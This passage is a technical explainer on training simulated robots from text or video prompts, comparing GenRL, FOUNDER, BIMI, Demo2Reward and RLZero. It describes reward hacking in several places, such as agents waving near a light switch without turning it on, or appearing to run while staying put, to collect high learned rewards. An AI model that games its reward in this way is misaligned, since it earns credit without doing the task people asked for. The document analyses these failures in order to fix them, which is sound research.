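"Praying" works as a prompt for kneeling because people in videos of prayer are often on their knees. The Walker has no arms to fold, so posture is the only part of the word's meaning it can reproduce. The person who wrote the prompt had to know that InternVideo2 would associate "praying" with kneeling, and rely on the rest of the meaning being lost. A user who did not know this might write "sitting on its knees" and get a different target.

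Mazzaglia and colleagues explain some of these choices. Video-language models are biased towards human actions, so naming another kind of body sometimes helps, as with the spider. An agent can walk in many ways, so words such as "fast" and "clean" narrow down the style. "The burner becomes red" describes a visible result instead of an action. Wording of this kind worked best on Google DeepMind's simulated phone.

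For flips, the researchers made a different adjustment, which was to the test itself. InternVideo2 has trouble telling directions apart, so they count a flip in either direction as successful. An agent told to do "backflips" can flip forwards every time and still get full marks, so it is impossible to tell from the score whether the word "back" had any effect.

### Prompt tuning as hidden supervision

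The researchers say that they tuned the prompts for InternVideo2 and that GenRL, like earlier methods, relies on such tuning. They add that the same wordings mostly helped SigLIP too. The paper omits how many wordings they tried and what evidence they used to choose among them. If they compared the scores of trained agents, they chose the prompts partly by using the simulator's reward functions, which GenRL is supposed to do without.

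In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) raised this objection to early work on language models. Researchers had reported that a model could learn a task from a handful of examples, but they had often used many more to choose the prompt. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only five labelled examples per task, those prompts did 5–7 percentage points worse than the best prompt chosen with the extra data, and not much better than prompts picked at random.

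Tuning a prompt on labelled data can reasonably be defended. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) agree that such a prompt is "no longer actually zero-shot", but they find that these prompts still work well on new data. A short phrase in ordinary language can encode little information about the answers. Picking the best of 16 wordings conveys at most four bits, far less than a reward function that scores every step.

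But a few bits of information can decide whether a policy succeeds. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a robot policy trained on labelled instructions succeeded every time when told to "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove". Testing both phrases and keeping the better one supplies very little information, but it raises the success rate by 94 percentage points. The defence also covers only new examples of the same task. In GenRL, each task has its own prompt, so a user with a new task would have to search for a prompt again.

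Prompt tuning is therefore a weak form of supervision, and its effect on GenRL's scores is unknown. GenRL still uses no language annotations, because nobody labelled the recordings, but 0.80 estimates what it achieves with prompts written by experts who could see how the system responded. Prompts fixed in advance would give a fairer estimate for ordinary users. The researchers did this in the humanoid experiment, where they kept the first wordings they tried.

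### What the recordings have to contain

Most of GenRL's recordings came from DreamerV3 agents that were learning particular tasks from the simulator's rewards. They supplied about 8.3 million of the 12.9 million images for the five environments, and 2.8 million of the 3.6 million in the kitchen. So for the 14 tasks in the data, an engineer had already written a reward function and an agent had already learned from it. GenRL's contribution was to find the right behaviour in a large unlabelled mixture when given only a sentence.

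The Walker experiment suggests that this help is not always necessary, since exploration alone gave the second-best results. Tasks that involve objects are harder, because random movement of a robot arm seldom opens anything, and the researchers found it difficult to add kitchen tasks beyond the original four. The agent could reach for the microwave on request. When they asked it to open the top-left double-door cabinet, it might reach for the cabinet but would not open it, probably because no recording showed that cabinet being opened.

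InternVideo2 was presumably trained on many videos of cabinets being opened, but that training does not provide the motor commands for this arm. Mazzaglia and colleagues consider this limitation to some extent inevitable for agents that learn from data.

### One target for each prompt

The connector outputs a probability distribution over latent states, and the reward formula samples the target from it. In practice, the researchers use the most likely state instead, because this makes training more stable. The policy therefore receives the same target whether that state was slightly or far more likely than the others.

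For "stand on one foot", one of the actual prompts, if the connector gave the left foot 55% of the probability and the right foot 45%, the target would show the left foot, just as it would at 99%. Either foot is fine for this task. But if a prompt could mean either of two kitchen drawers, the agent would practise opening one as if the choice were certain.

Passing the full probabilities to the policy would probably not solve this. The connector learned them from video clips, so they reflect details that the embedding leaves out, such as the exact angle of a leg, rather than the range of things a person might mean by a sentence. Some of the ambiguity may also be lost earlier, in the aligner. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to return the average of the possible answers, so a sentence with two readings could be mapped to a point between the two.

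### Looking at the target before training

GenRL users can catch such mistakes before spending hours training a policy, because the world model's decoder can turn the target states for a prompt into pictures for them to check. With most earlier methods, the only way to find out which behaviour a prompt rewards was to train an agent and watch it. The project page, *Multimodal foundation world models for generalist embodied agents*, shows decoded targets for "doing the moonwalk", "downward facing dog (yoga pose)" and a dozen other prompts.

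A user who typed "praying" could check that the figure kneels, and one who cared which foot was used could see which foot the target shows. The researchers recommend using the pictures to tune prompts, which would make the tuning more defensible. The tuning would still depend on human judgement, but any user can provide that judgement without a reward function.

The usefulness of this check depends on the quality of the decoder. In the video game Minecraft, GenRL produced the right type of landscape for a prompt, but the images were blurry, and a larger model added only some detail. The researchers think this level of detail may be enough for "navigate to a beach" but not for "attack a zombie". A clip of a few frames also cannot show what the agent should do after the clip ends.

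Even a sharp picture may show something the agent cannot do. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) used two large video generators to produce videos of a robot carrying out unfamiliar tasks, then converted the videos into movements. At most 0.4% of the attempts succeeded, and the others often failed because the generated gripper had an impossible shape. GenRL's targets should be more realistic, since its connector learned from the agent's own recordings. For the unopened cabinet, the picture might even have served as a warning, because a world model trained without recordings of the open cabinet has little basis for drawing it.

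Finally, the picture shows the target, not the behaviour that training will produce. RLZero, a later method, imitates an imagined video directly, whereas GenRL maximises a similarity score. A high score does not guarantee success. When *FOUNDER* (2025) reran GenRL, some agents waved an arm near the light switch without turning it on.

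## High scores without the task being done

The agents that waved an arm near the light switch came from a comparison between GenRL and its 2025 successor, *FOUNDER*. GenRL's average score for turning on the light was 0.00 over six training runs. Its reward measures how closely the agent's state resembles a target state, so the reward can be high even when the one detail that matters is missing.

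An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each state is a list of two numbers. The first mostly reflects the arm's position, and the second mostly reflects the light. The prompt's target is (0.8, 0.6). Each list, treated as a vector, has length 1, so the cosine between two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

| State | List | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
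| Hand near switch, light off | (0.9, 0.436) | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.436 = 0.98 |
| Light on, hand gone | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.866 = 0.92 |

Over 100 steps, an agent that holds its hand near the switch collects about 98 points, and one that turns on the light and moves away collects about 92, so training favours holding the hand near the switch. Real latent states have many more entries, but the imbalance is plausible because a robot arm probably takes up much more of a 64 × 64 image than a lamp does.

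### Counting the steps to a goal

FOUNDER keeps GenRL's video-language model, its aligner and most of its recordings, but it changes both the target and the reward.

GenRL's target is a sequence of states, each describing a single image. FOUNDER maps the prompt to one goal state, which also includes the world model's running summary of the past, so it can contain information about movement. The mapping Q learns in much the same way as GenRL's connector, but from the embedding e of an eight-frame clip it predicts only the world model's state at the last frame. Training minimises

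KL[ Q(· | eₜ) ‖ WM(· | images and actions up to t) ],

where WM is the world model's own distribution over states. Another network has to rebuild the embedding from the predicted state, which discourages Q from discarding what happened earlier in the clip.

The new reward is

r = −D(zₜ, z_g),

where zₜ is the agent's current state, z_g is the goal state, and D is a network that predicts how many steps lie between them. D learns from the same recordings. If two states are c steps apart in a sequence of length T, the correct answer is c/T, so states 16 steps apart in a sequence of 64 have a distance of 0.25. For states from two different recordings, the correct answer is always 1, the maximum. This makes D a rough measure, because two such states might really be only one action apart. But D depends on what follows from what in the agent's environment, and a hand beside a dark lamp still has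 some steps to go.

Neither change needs text labels or rewards, since both networks learn from images and actions alone.

### Which change fixed which failure

The researchers also tested each change separately. The scores again run from 0 for a random agent to 1 for an expert.

| Task | GenRL | GenRL with step count | Goal state with cosine | FOUNDER (goal state with step count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
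| Kitchen light | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen burner | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Walker walks | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Walker runs | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Cheetah runs | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| All 19 tasks | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Using the goal state alone solves the light switch task, even though the reward is still a cosine, and using the step count alone nearly solves it. So the cosine does not always favour waving near the switch, though it does in the invented example. The failure appeared only when GenRL combined a cosine with a sequence of target images. The researchers blame the step-by-step matching, which is poorly suited to tasks whose goal is a fixed state.

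On the three walking and running tasks in the table, either change alone lowered GenRL's score, while the two together roughly matched or beat it. With the goal state and a cosine, agents performed well early in training and then got worse. Their true reward fell as the learned reward rose, a pattern that Google DeepMind's researchers looked for in 2023 but did not see. By the end, the agents stayed where they started or crept forward while appearing to run. A single goal state contains only one moment of a run, so an agent can score highly by imitating how that moment looks without going anywhere. The researchers think the step count adds the missing information about time. With it, the learned and true rewards mostly rose together.

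However, the step count lowered the score on the burner from 1.00 to 0.60. FOUNDER also remained weak at pushing a kettle (0.33) and making the Stickman run (0.48). FOUNDER's own team ran the comparison that put it ahead of GenRL overall, 0.81 to 0.60. GenRL scored 0.46 on the light in its original paper, so the size of FOUNDER's lead is less certain than the lead itself.

Tests with video prompts also suggest that GenRL relies on appearance. The researchers prompted agents to run or flip with videos of a different simulated body. FOUNDER did best in 11 of the 12 combinations, and it was the only method to succeed with the Cheetah, whose body differs most from the other two. When the videos showed kitchen tasks from an unfamiliar camera angle, GenRL did worst of all the methods. An agent that matches pictures gets little guidance from a prompt that shows the same task with another body or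 from another viewpoint.

### How well the learned reward tracks the true one

A policy's final score depends on the quality of both the reward and the training, so the researchers also compared the rewards directly. For attempts recorded during training on seven movement tasks, they correlated each attempt's learned reward with its true reward from the simulator. The average correlation was 0.54 for FOUNDER, 0.12 for GenRL, and −0.02 for the reward based on cosine similarity to the goal state.

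The correlations behind these averages vary widely between tasks. For the Walker running task, GenRL's correlation was higher than FOUNDER's (0.77 against 0.58). For the Walker standing task, FOUNDER's correlation was −0.11, yet its agent matched the expert. None of the seven tasks takes place in the kitchen, so the correlations are not direct evidence about the light switch.

The researchers then used each reward to sort the attempts into good and bad. FOUNDER's reward classed no bad attempts as good, but it recognised only 47% of the good ones. GenRL's reward recognised a similar share, 44%, but more than half of the attempts it classed as good were bad. The two systems therefore differ mainly in their false positives, which are rewards for behaviour that did not fulfil the instruction.

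### Negated, reordered and unfinished instructions

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, had already studied how these two kinds of error affect learning. They used three environments where the task itself rarely rewards the agent: the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where the agent has to touch objects in a set order. The agent received written instructions one at a time (97 for Montezuma's Revenge), and a CLIP model scored how well its recent behaviour matched the current instruction.

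These reward models had much more help than GenRL's. Huang and colleagues trained them further on recordings of experts with matching instructions, about 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid and 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They then altered matching pairs so that the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction:

- To test negation, they changed "do" to "do not", or played the recording backwards.
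- To test order, they joined two tasks together and swapped them in either the recording or the text.
- To test completeness, they joined two tasks and cut one of them from the recording or the text.

The altered pairs still got high scores, even though the training had included similar pairs as examples of what to reject. A model with this weakness would reward an agent for picking up a tool when the instruction was to pick it up and then fix a machine. It could also reward an agent for doing maintenance before switching off the machinery.

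The method of giving out rewards made the problem worse. In the two earlier systems that Huang and colleagues tested, Pixl2R and ELLM, the agent collected similarity scores until they added up to 2, then moved on to the next instruction. An agent that stood in a place with a score of 0.5 would reach 2 in four steps without completing the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

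Agents trained with these rewards scored lower in all three environments than agents trained by the same algorithm without them, though only slightly in Montezuma's Revenge. They also did worse than agents given a simple exploration reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In Minigrid, agents scored 55.5 with the exploration reward alone, but adding Pixl2R's instruction-based reward lowered the score to 17.3.

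Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict this problem. In Crafter, 98% of the clips that one reward model accepted were correct, yet the agent trained with it did much worse than one with no instructions. Some of that failure was due to the instructions, which did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. But Huang and colleagues point out that training also takes an agent into situations missing from the test recordings, where false positives are much more common.

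### Why false positives do more harm

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced the CLIP model with artificial rewards based on the game's internal data, so they could control the errors. One version left out some of the rewards for reaching intermediate goals. Another gave all of those rewards but added small false rewards of 0.1 at wrong places on the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more. The comparison is inexact because leaving out 20% of the correct rewards and adding false rewards to 20% of the map are not errors of equal size.

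A second experiment in Montezuma's Revenge is easier to interpret. The agent had to cross three rooms and leave through a door. The agent always received an exploration reward, and the researchers varied what they added to that reward.

| Added reward | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct rewards for each instruction | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each intermediate goal | 0.183 | 73.3% |
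| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The learning score is higher when the agent collects more reward sooner. An agent with no added reward, which is equivalent to having a reward model that misses every success, still did far better than one with false positives. When the order of the instructions did not matter, the agent kept trying to follow the last one, "walk left to the door", without first collecting the key. It could still have earned the maximum by following every instruction, but it rarely did.

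Correct instructions also slowed learning when the agent following them had no exploration reward. An agent that only explored learned faster because it jumped straight to a rope, while the instructions led to the same rope by way of a ladder and a conveyor belt.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They treat the extra reward as an estimate, h(s), of the reward still to come from state s. If the task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and each step of delay multiplies its value by γ, then a state n steps from the goal has a true value of

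V*(s) = γⁿ.

Suppose an agent has missed an instruction and must go back for it, which leaves it 100 steps from the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its state is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the reward model wrongly counts the instruction as done, the agent may seem only 20 steps away, and the estimated value is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A theorem from earlier work gives an upper limit on the harm that such errors can do. The limit is made up of two sums:

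- The first adds up how far h falls short of the true value along the path of the best possible policy. Underestimates make it larger.
- The second adds up how far h exceeds the best achievable value, with the extra reward included, along the path of the agent's own policy. Overestimates make it larger.

If h is conservative enough at every state, the second sum is never positive, and only the first one matters. A single overestimate can break this guarantee. The second sum can then keep growing, because training steers the agent towards overrated states, which make up more and more of its path. Underestimates don't have this effect, because training doesn't steer the agent back to a success that earned no reward.

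The argument compares upper limits, so it shows that overestimates can do more damage, not that they always will. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, with long sequences and few true rewards, may exaggerate the harm. Rewarding a partly correct attempt can help an agent explore. If the model makes only false negatives but never recognises a success, the agent may learn nothing.

### A reward given once, above a threshold

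Huang and colleagues' solution, BIMI (for "binary mutual information"), gives a single reward for each instruction:

r = max( 1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0 ).

Here p(l | τ) is the model's score for how well the behaviour τ fits the instruction l. The term in square brackets is 1 if this score reaches the threshold q, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set q so that about 90% of known correct pairs pass. This limits missed successes in familiar situations, but it does not limit how many failures pass.

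The term p(l) is the fraction of steps in the previous round of training at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If the model classified the agent as climbing a ladder at 30% of those steps, the reward for climbing the ladder falls from 1 to 0.7. Signals that appear constantly are rewarded less because they are more likely to be false.

In Minigrid, BIMI roughly tripled the score of Pixl2R, from 12.4 to 37.5, and most of the gain came from the threshold and from giving the reward only once. In Montezuma's Revenge, it raised the score by 14%. In Crafter, it lowered the score by 15%, because an agent has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive, and BIMI treats frequent success as a likely error.

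BIMI makes a faulty reward less harmful, but on its own it still did worse than the exploration reward in all three environments. Combined with that reward, the instructions clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, where the combination did much better than exploration alone (0.267 against 0.174). The combination did about as well as exploration alone in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter.

### Judges that answer in words

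A threshold can also help with newer VLMs that answer questions. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL to judge from video whether a robot had finished its task. When asked for a plain yes or no on 40 human-labeled attempts, the model accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives.

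When an agent learns from experience generated by a learned video model, false positives can come from the video model as well as the judge. If the video model shows a failed attempt as a success, even a perfect judge would approve it. Guo and colleagues tested a video model by replaying the commands from 50 real interactions in it. When its additional training included only expert demonstrations, it showed 11 of 20 failures as successes. Adding recordings of the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, reduced this to 1 of 20.

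Specialised training and greater general ability have not removed the problem. Lee and colleagues tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed partly to estimate a robot's progress. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) used general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, to reward robots and found that most failures came from reward hacking. The models often gave partial credit when an object was near its target or lined up with it, the same error as rewarding a hand near a light switch. The paper's own specialised model more often failed in the opposite way. It usually identified unfinished tasks correctly, but its rewards were sometimes too uniform or noisy to learn from.

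### Searching for a better instruction

The nut-assembly agent that collected high rewards without ever finishing its task was rewarded by a judge of this newer kind. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, researchers gave Qwen3-VL the instruction "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg" and asked it after every step whether the robot had succeeded. When they checked the judge on demonstrations, it accepted 5.3% of the clips showing an unfinished task and only 0.6% of those showing a finished one. Its false positive rate was low, but it was still almost nine times as likely to reward an unfinished attempt as a finished one.

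The researchers' solution, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge unchanged and searches for an instruction that makes its answers more accurate. For simulated tasks, it starts from three successful demonstrations with a label at each step for whether the task is finished. It cuts each demonstration into clips that begin at the start and end at every possible step, so a demonstration of 100 steps provides 100 test cases. The search then repeats four steps:

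1. The judge labels the clips using the current instruction.
2. A second VLM receives the instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five examples of its mistakes.
3. The second VLM writes a new instruction.
4. The new instruction replaces the old one if it scores higher on the clips.

The score is

O = TNR + 0.01 × TPR,

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that it accepts. With a weight of only 0.01, missing every success costs as much as accepting one in a hundred failures. This is the preference for false negatives that Huang and colleagues had argued for, in a much stronger form.

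It also means the search can get stuck on an instruction that makes the judge reject everything. Such an instruction scores 1.00, very close to the maximum of 1.01, and the search rarely finds a better one afterwards. The researchers therefore run the search ten times, with 100 steps each and two different models as the writer, and keep the best instruction.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
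|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros were measured on the same few demonstrations that the search used to choose the instructions, so they do not estimate the error rate on new attempts. The training results are better evidence. Agents learned both the can task and the square-nut task better with the new instructions than with the old ones. They improved on the square-nut task even though the judge had become much worse at recognising success, which supports the view that false positives matter more than missed successes. The comparison is rough because the judge in these experiments gave only one verdict, at the end of each attempt.

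On four other simulated tasks, Demo2Reward did better than every other VLM reward tested, including Lee and colleagues' specialised model, which may have performed poorly because it was trained on data from real robots. On a physical arm putting a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-written test of success based on the arm's position. After about 100 attempts, the arm's success rate was 20% higher with Demo2Reward than with the original instruction. A larger judge did not help in the two simulated tasks where it was tested, and asking the judge to explain its reasoning made the resulting policies worse.

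Many of the new instructions state what a careful person would have meant. For the can, the judge has to check that it is in a compartment and that the gripper has let go. Other instructions are strange. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge sees it as red. Under another, a mug under a coffee machine counts only if there is also a "small green dot" near the spout. One version of the instruction for closing a box requires the robot to lift the box off the table, although nobody had asked for that. Agents trained with different versions reached similar success rates, so these conditions seem to have done little harm in the scenes where the search found them. But the researchers warn that an instruction could fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the visual conditions change.

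The repair also brings back supervision that a prompt was supposed to replace, because someone has to provide successful demonstrations of every new task and mark when each one succeeds. The only examples of failure are the earlier parts of attempts that went on to succeed. Demonstrations of a robot opening the middle drawer contain many clips of a closed drawer but none of the robot opening the wrong one, so the search could not detect an instruction that rewards that mistake.

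## How RLZero imitates an imagined video instead of maximising a score

GenRL, FOUNDER and the CLIP-based systems all train a policy to raise a score, and training can find behaviour that scores well without doing the task. In *RL Zero*, Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this with a system called RLZero, which turns a text prompt into a short video and computes a policy that imitates it, without further training. They argue that a score can be hacked, whereas imitation "admits a unique solution that matches the imagined behavior".

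The title of the first version referred to behaviour "without any supervision". In the published version, *RLZero*, Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) changed this to "without in-domain supervision". The new wording is more accurate because the system still gets the meaning of words from captioned internet images and videos.

### Imagine, project, imitate

RLZero goes through three steps for each prompt:

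1. **Imagine.** A video generator borrowed from GenRL turns the sentence into 32 frames showing the agent's body in its simulated surroundings.
2. **Project.** SigLIP, the image-text model, searches the agent's recordings for the real frames that look most like the imagined ones.
3. **Imitate.** A model trained in advance computes a policy that visits states similar to those in the retrieved frames.

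The second step is needed because imagined frames can show impossible poses and contain no physical measurements. Each recorded frame comes with the agent's joint positions and speeds, so retrieving a frame also retrieves a state that the agent reached. A single frame doesn't show speed, so the search compares short sequences, usually of three or five frames, and picks the recorded sequence whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to those of the imagined sequence.

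All this takes about 25 seconds, most of it spent on the search. GenRL needed three to five hours of training per prompt in the same experiments.

### Behaviour foundation models

The last step is fast because the model has already learned many behaviours. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains on recordings without rewards and can then immediately output approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards. The model has a single policy network with an extra input, the code z, which in RLZero is a list of 128 numbers. One code might make the agent walk, and another might make it do a headstand.

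RLZero uses a forward-backward model, which represents the states a policy leads to separately from the rewards in those states. For each policy, the model learns the successor measure M(s, a, s⁺). This is the expected time the agent will spend in state s⁺ after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying M by the reward in each future state and adding up the results gives the expected total reward. Since M does not depend on the reward, the model can learn it from unlabelled recordings.

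The model approximates M with two shorter lists of numbers, F and B:

M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺)

Here ρ(s⁺) is the frequency of s⁺ in the recordings. During training, the model tries out many random codes. For each one, it adjusts F and B to predict where the policy leads, and adjusts the policy to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Each code therefore stands for both a reward function and a policy that maximises it. To find the code for a new reward r, the model only has to take an average over recorded states:

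z = E[ r(s) B(s) ]

Most of RLZero's recordings came from an exploration algorithm. For the Stickman, exploration alone found few meaningful behaviours, so the researchers added two million steps from agents trained on ordinary reward functions for basic movements such as running. As with GenRL, some skills came from rewards that engineers had written.

### How regression turns a reward into a code

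The average above solves a regression problem. The model describes each state by a list of learned features, φ(s), and can represent only rewards of the form φ(s)ᵀz. Given a reward r, it chooses the z that minimises the average squared error:

E[ (φ(s)ᵀz − r(s))² ]

If some z fits the reward exactly and the model has learned perfectly, the resulting policy is optimal. Otherwise, the policy is based on an approximation of the reward.

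In an example with three equally likely states, only the second should earn a reward. For z = (a, b), the total squared error is a² + (b − 1)² + (a + b)², which is smallest when 2a + b = 0 and a + 2b = 1. This gives z = (−1/3, 2/3).

| State | Features | Intended reward | Reward under z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 0 | −1/3 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Third | (1, 1) | 0 | 1/3 |

The third state should earn nothing, but it gets half as much as the goal. No code can fit all three rewards because the third state's features are the sum of the other two states' features, which forces its reward to be the sum of theirs.

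This can change what the agent does. With RLZero's discount factor of 0.98, a reward 35 steps away is worth 49% of its full value. An agent already in the third state would stay there forever if the second state were 35 steps away and the agent earned nothing on the way.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe the same fault in full-sized models. When high-reward states are rare, the regression mostly fits the common low-reward states and can assign high rewards to some of them. Their method, BLS, starts from the regression's answer and widens the gap between states that should have high rewards and states that should not, while keeping the rewards close to the original fit. In the three-state example, this pushes the code towards (−1, 1), which gives the second state a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. The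 total squared error triples, but the goal is easier to distinguish from the other states. BLS improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with finely graded rewards, without retraining the underlying model.

### Turning the video into a reward

To imitate a video, RLZero first turns it into a reward. Let ρ_E(s) be the frequency of state s among the retrieved frames, and ρ(s) its frequency in all the recordings. The reward is their ratio:

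r(s) = ρ_E(s) / ρ(s)

A state that makes up 20% of the retrieved frames but 1% of the recordings gets a reward of 20. A state equally common in both gets 1, and one that never appears in the retrieved frames gets 0. When this reward goes into the formula for z, the recorded frequencies cancel out, so z is the average of B over the retrieved frames.

*Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) introduced this shortcut for imitating real demonstrations. From a single demonstration, it achieved 69% of the expert's total reward on average and took less than five seconds. A conventional method that trained for about seven hours achieved 70%. The shortcut therefore works well when the demonstration shows the right behaviour and the agent could have produced it.

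Sikchi and colleagues justify the reward by starting from the KL divergence between the states the policy visits, ρ_π, and those in the video:

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = −J(π, log(ρ_E / ρ)) + KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ)

J is the policy's expected total reward when the reward is the logarithm of the ratio. The researchers then simplify the formula in two ways. They drop the last term, which is there to keep the policy close to the recordings, on the grounds that the model can only produce behaviour from its recordings anyway. They also replace the logarithm with the plain ratio, which avoids training a classifier for every prompt. The second change made little difference in their tests, where the win rate was 83.2% with the plain ratio and 82.4% with the classifier.

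### Comparison with GenRL and similarity rewards

The researchers gave RLZero 25 prompts for the Walker, Quadruped, Cheetah and Stickman, including "do lunges" and "crawl like a worm", with five random seeds each. GPT-4o compared a video of each result with one from a baseline agent and chose the better match for the prompt. The baseline used TD3 with SigLIP's image-text similarity as its reward. Further comparisons used IQL, another algorithm that learns from recordings.

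| Method | Win rate against the baseline | Imitation score | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, image similarity (the baseline) | – | 115 | 0.908 |
| IQL, image similarity | 51.2% | 149 | 0.926 |
| TD3, video similarity | 40.0% | 88 | 0.927 |
| IQL, video similarity | 44.8% | 119 | 0.936 |
| GenRL | 76.8% | 246 | not reported |
| RLZero | 83.2% | 295 | 0.933 |

RLZero clearly did better than the methods that used similarity as a reward, but its lead over GenRL is much less certain. The judge never compared the two directly. RLZero won 104 of its 125 comparisons and GenRL won 96 of its own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The imitation score favours RLZero because it measures how well each agent matches the retrieved frames, which is what RLZero is designed to do.

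A win also means only that the judge preferred the agent's video to the baseline's, not that the agent did the task. Sikchi and colleagues did not collect human ratings, but they cite earlier research that found up to 79.3% correspondence between the judgements of models of this kind and human preferences.

The last column supports their case against similarity rewards. InternVideo2 scored IQL's behaviour slightly higher than RLZero's on average, although IQL won only about half as often. For the Cheetah prompt "Stand in place like a dog", IQL scored 0.98 for similarity but lost all five comparisons. The researchers found that behaviour quite different from the prompt often scored higher, and they advise against using this measure for evaluation.

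### Videos of other bodies

A user with a suitable video can skip the first step. The researchers tried 17 clips from YouTube and AI video generators, including yoga poses, an animated cartwheel and a cat doing a handstand. SigLIP matched each frame to the most similar recorded picture of the agent, even though the bodies in the clips differed from the agent's.

GPT-4o preferred RLZero's results to those of SMODICE, a method that trains a new policy for each clip, in 80% of comparisons for the Stickman and in all of them for a 3D humanoid. But SMODICE was a weak baseline on the humanoid, where its imitation score was below 0.2 for four of the seven clips, against about 200 for RLZero. RLZero also had an advantage on the humanoid because it used Meta Motivo, which could already produce many human movements because Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues had trained it with motion-capture recordings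 of people.

RLZero did worst on one of the simpler poses, a Stickman in downward-facing dog, where it won one of five comparisons. It won all five when the pose included a raised leg.

### Is the matching policy unique?

The claim that imitation avoids reward hacking assumes that the policy matches the video, which the simplified mathematics does not guarantee. Suppose a video shows a figure standing for 75% of the time and crouching for 25%, and each pose makes up 10% of the recordings. The reward for each pose is its share of the video divided by its share of the recordings, so standing earns 7.5 and crouching 2.5. If the agent can hold either pose, it earns the most by standing all the time. The simplification drops a term that would have penalised this.

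Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, show that the problem is more general. Matching a distribution of states may be impossible to express as a sum of rewards, and a standard forward-backward model may not contain a policy that matches it, because its policies tend to choose the same action every time they are in a given state. In a toy environment, they had such a model imitate an expert that acted partly at random. It scored 0.67, against 0.79 for a version that also learns random policies. The difference was smaller in some harder environments when only the visited states had to match, as in RLZero, and it almost disappeared for the Walker.

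Even a perfect match would not determine a single policy. Pirotta and colleagues give an example with two states, where one policy always switches between them and the other always stays put. Averaged over both starting states, the two policies spend the same amount of time in each state.

The average that produces z also discards the order of the frames. Pirotta and colleagues say this caused no problems in their tests because each state included speed, which helps to distinguish sitting down from standing up. Losing the order is more of a problem for "walk forward, then sit", since one code has to cover both parts. Shvetsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan, Don't Pose*, consider a single code too limited for such prompts, so they generate a sequence of codes. However, they went back to labelled data to learn how sentences correspond to sequences, including one collection of 14,616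 human movements with 44,970 written descriptions.

The code is unique, since the formula always gives the same average for the same frames. This does not prevent reward hacking, because a faulty score can also have exactly one best policy, and that policy can be wrong. The code also inherits the regression error. If a video shows only the second state in the earlier example, the ratio there is 3, and the code is (−1, 2). The second state then scores 2 and the third scores 1, although the third never appears in the video.

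RLZero still removes one important cause of reward hacking. It never trains the agent to get a high score from SigLIP, because it uses SigLIP only to select frames from existing recordings. That should make it harder for the agent to exploit SigLIP's errors, but the researchers did not test how often RLZero's own reward leads to the wrong behaviour.

### When the imagined video is wrong

RLZero tries to match the video, so any mistake in the video becomes part of the goal. The video generator failed to produce a proper kick for the Walker, a bunny hop for the Quadruped, a front roll for the Cheetah and a raised hand for the Stickman. The researchers chose the 25 test prompts with the generator's abilities in mind, so the 83.2% win rate is weak evidence of how well RLZero handles prompts that the generator cannot depict.

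Retrieval can go wrong even when the video is right. SigLIP sometimes matched the background instead of the body. The Walker's head and legs look almost alike, so the search could also return a pose with its body parts swapped. The agent would then imitate the wrong pose and could still get a high imitation score.

As with GenRL's decoded targets, users can check the video before the agent moves, and here they can check the retrieved frames too.

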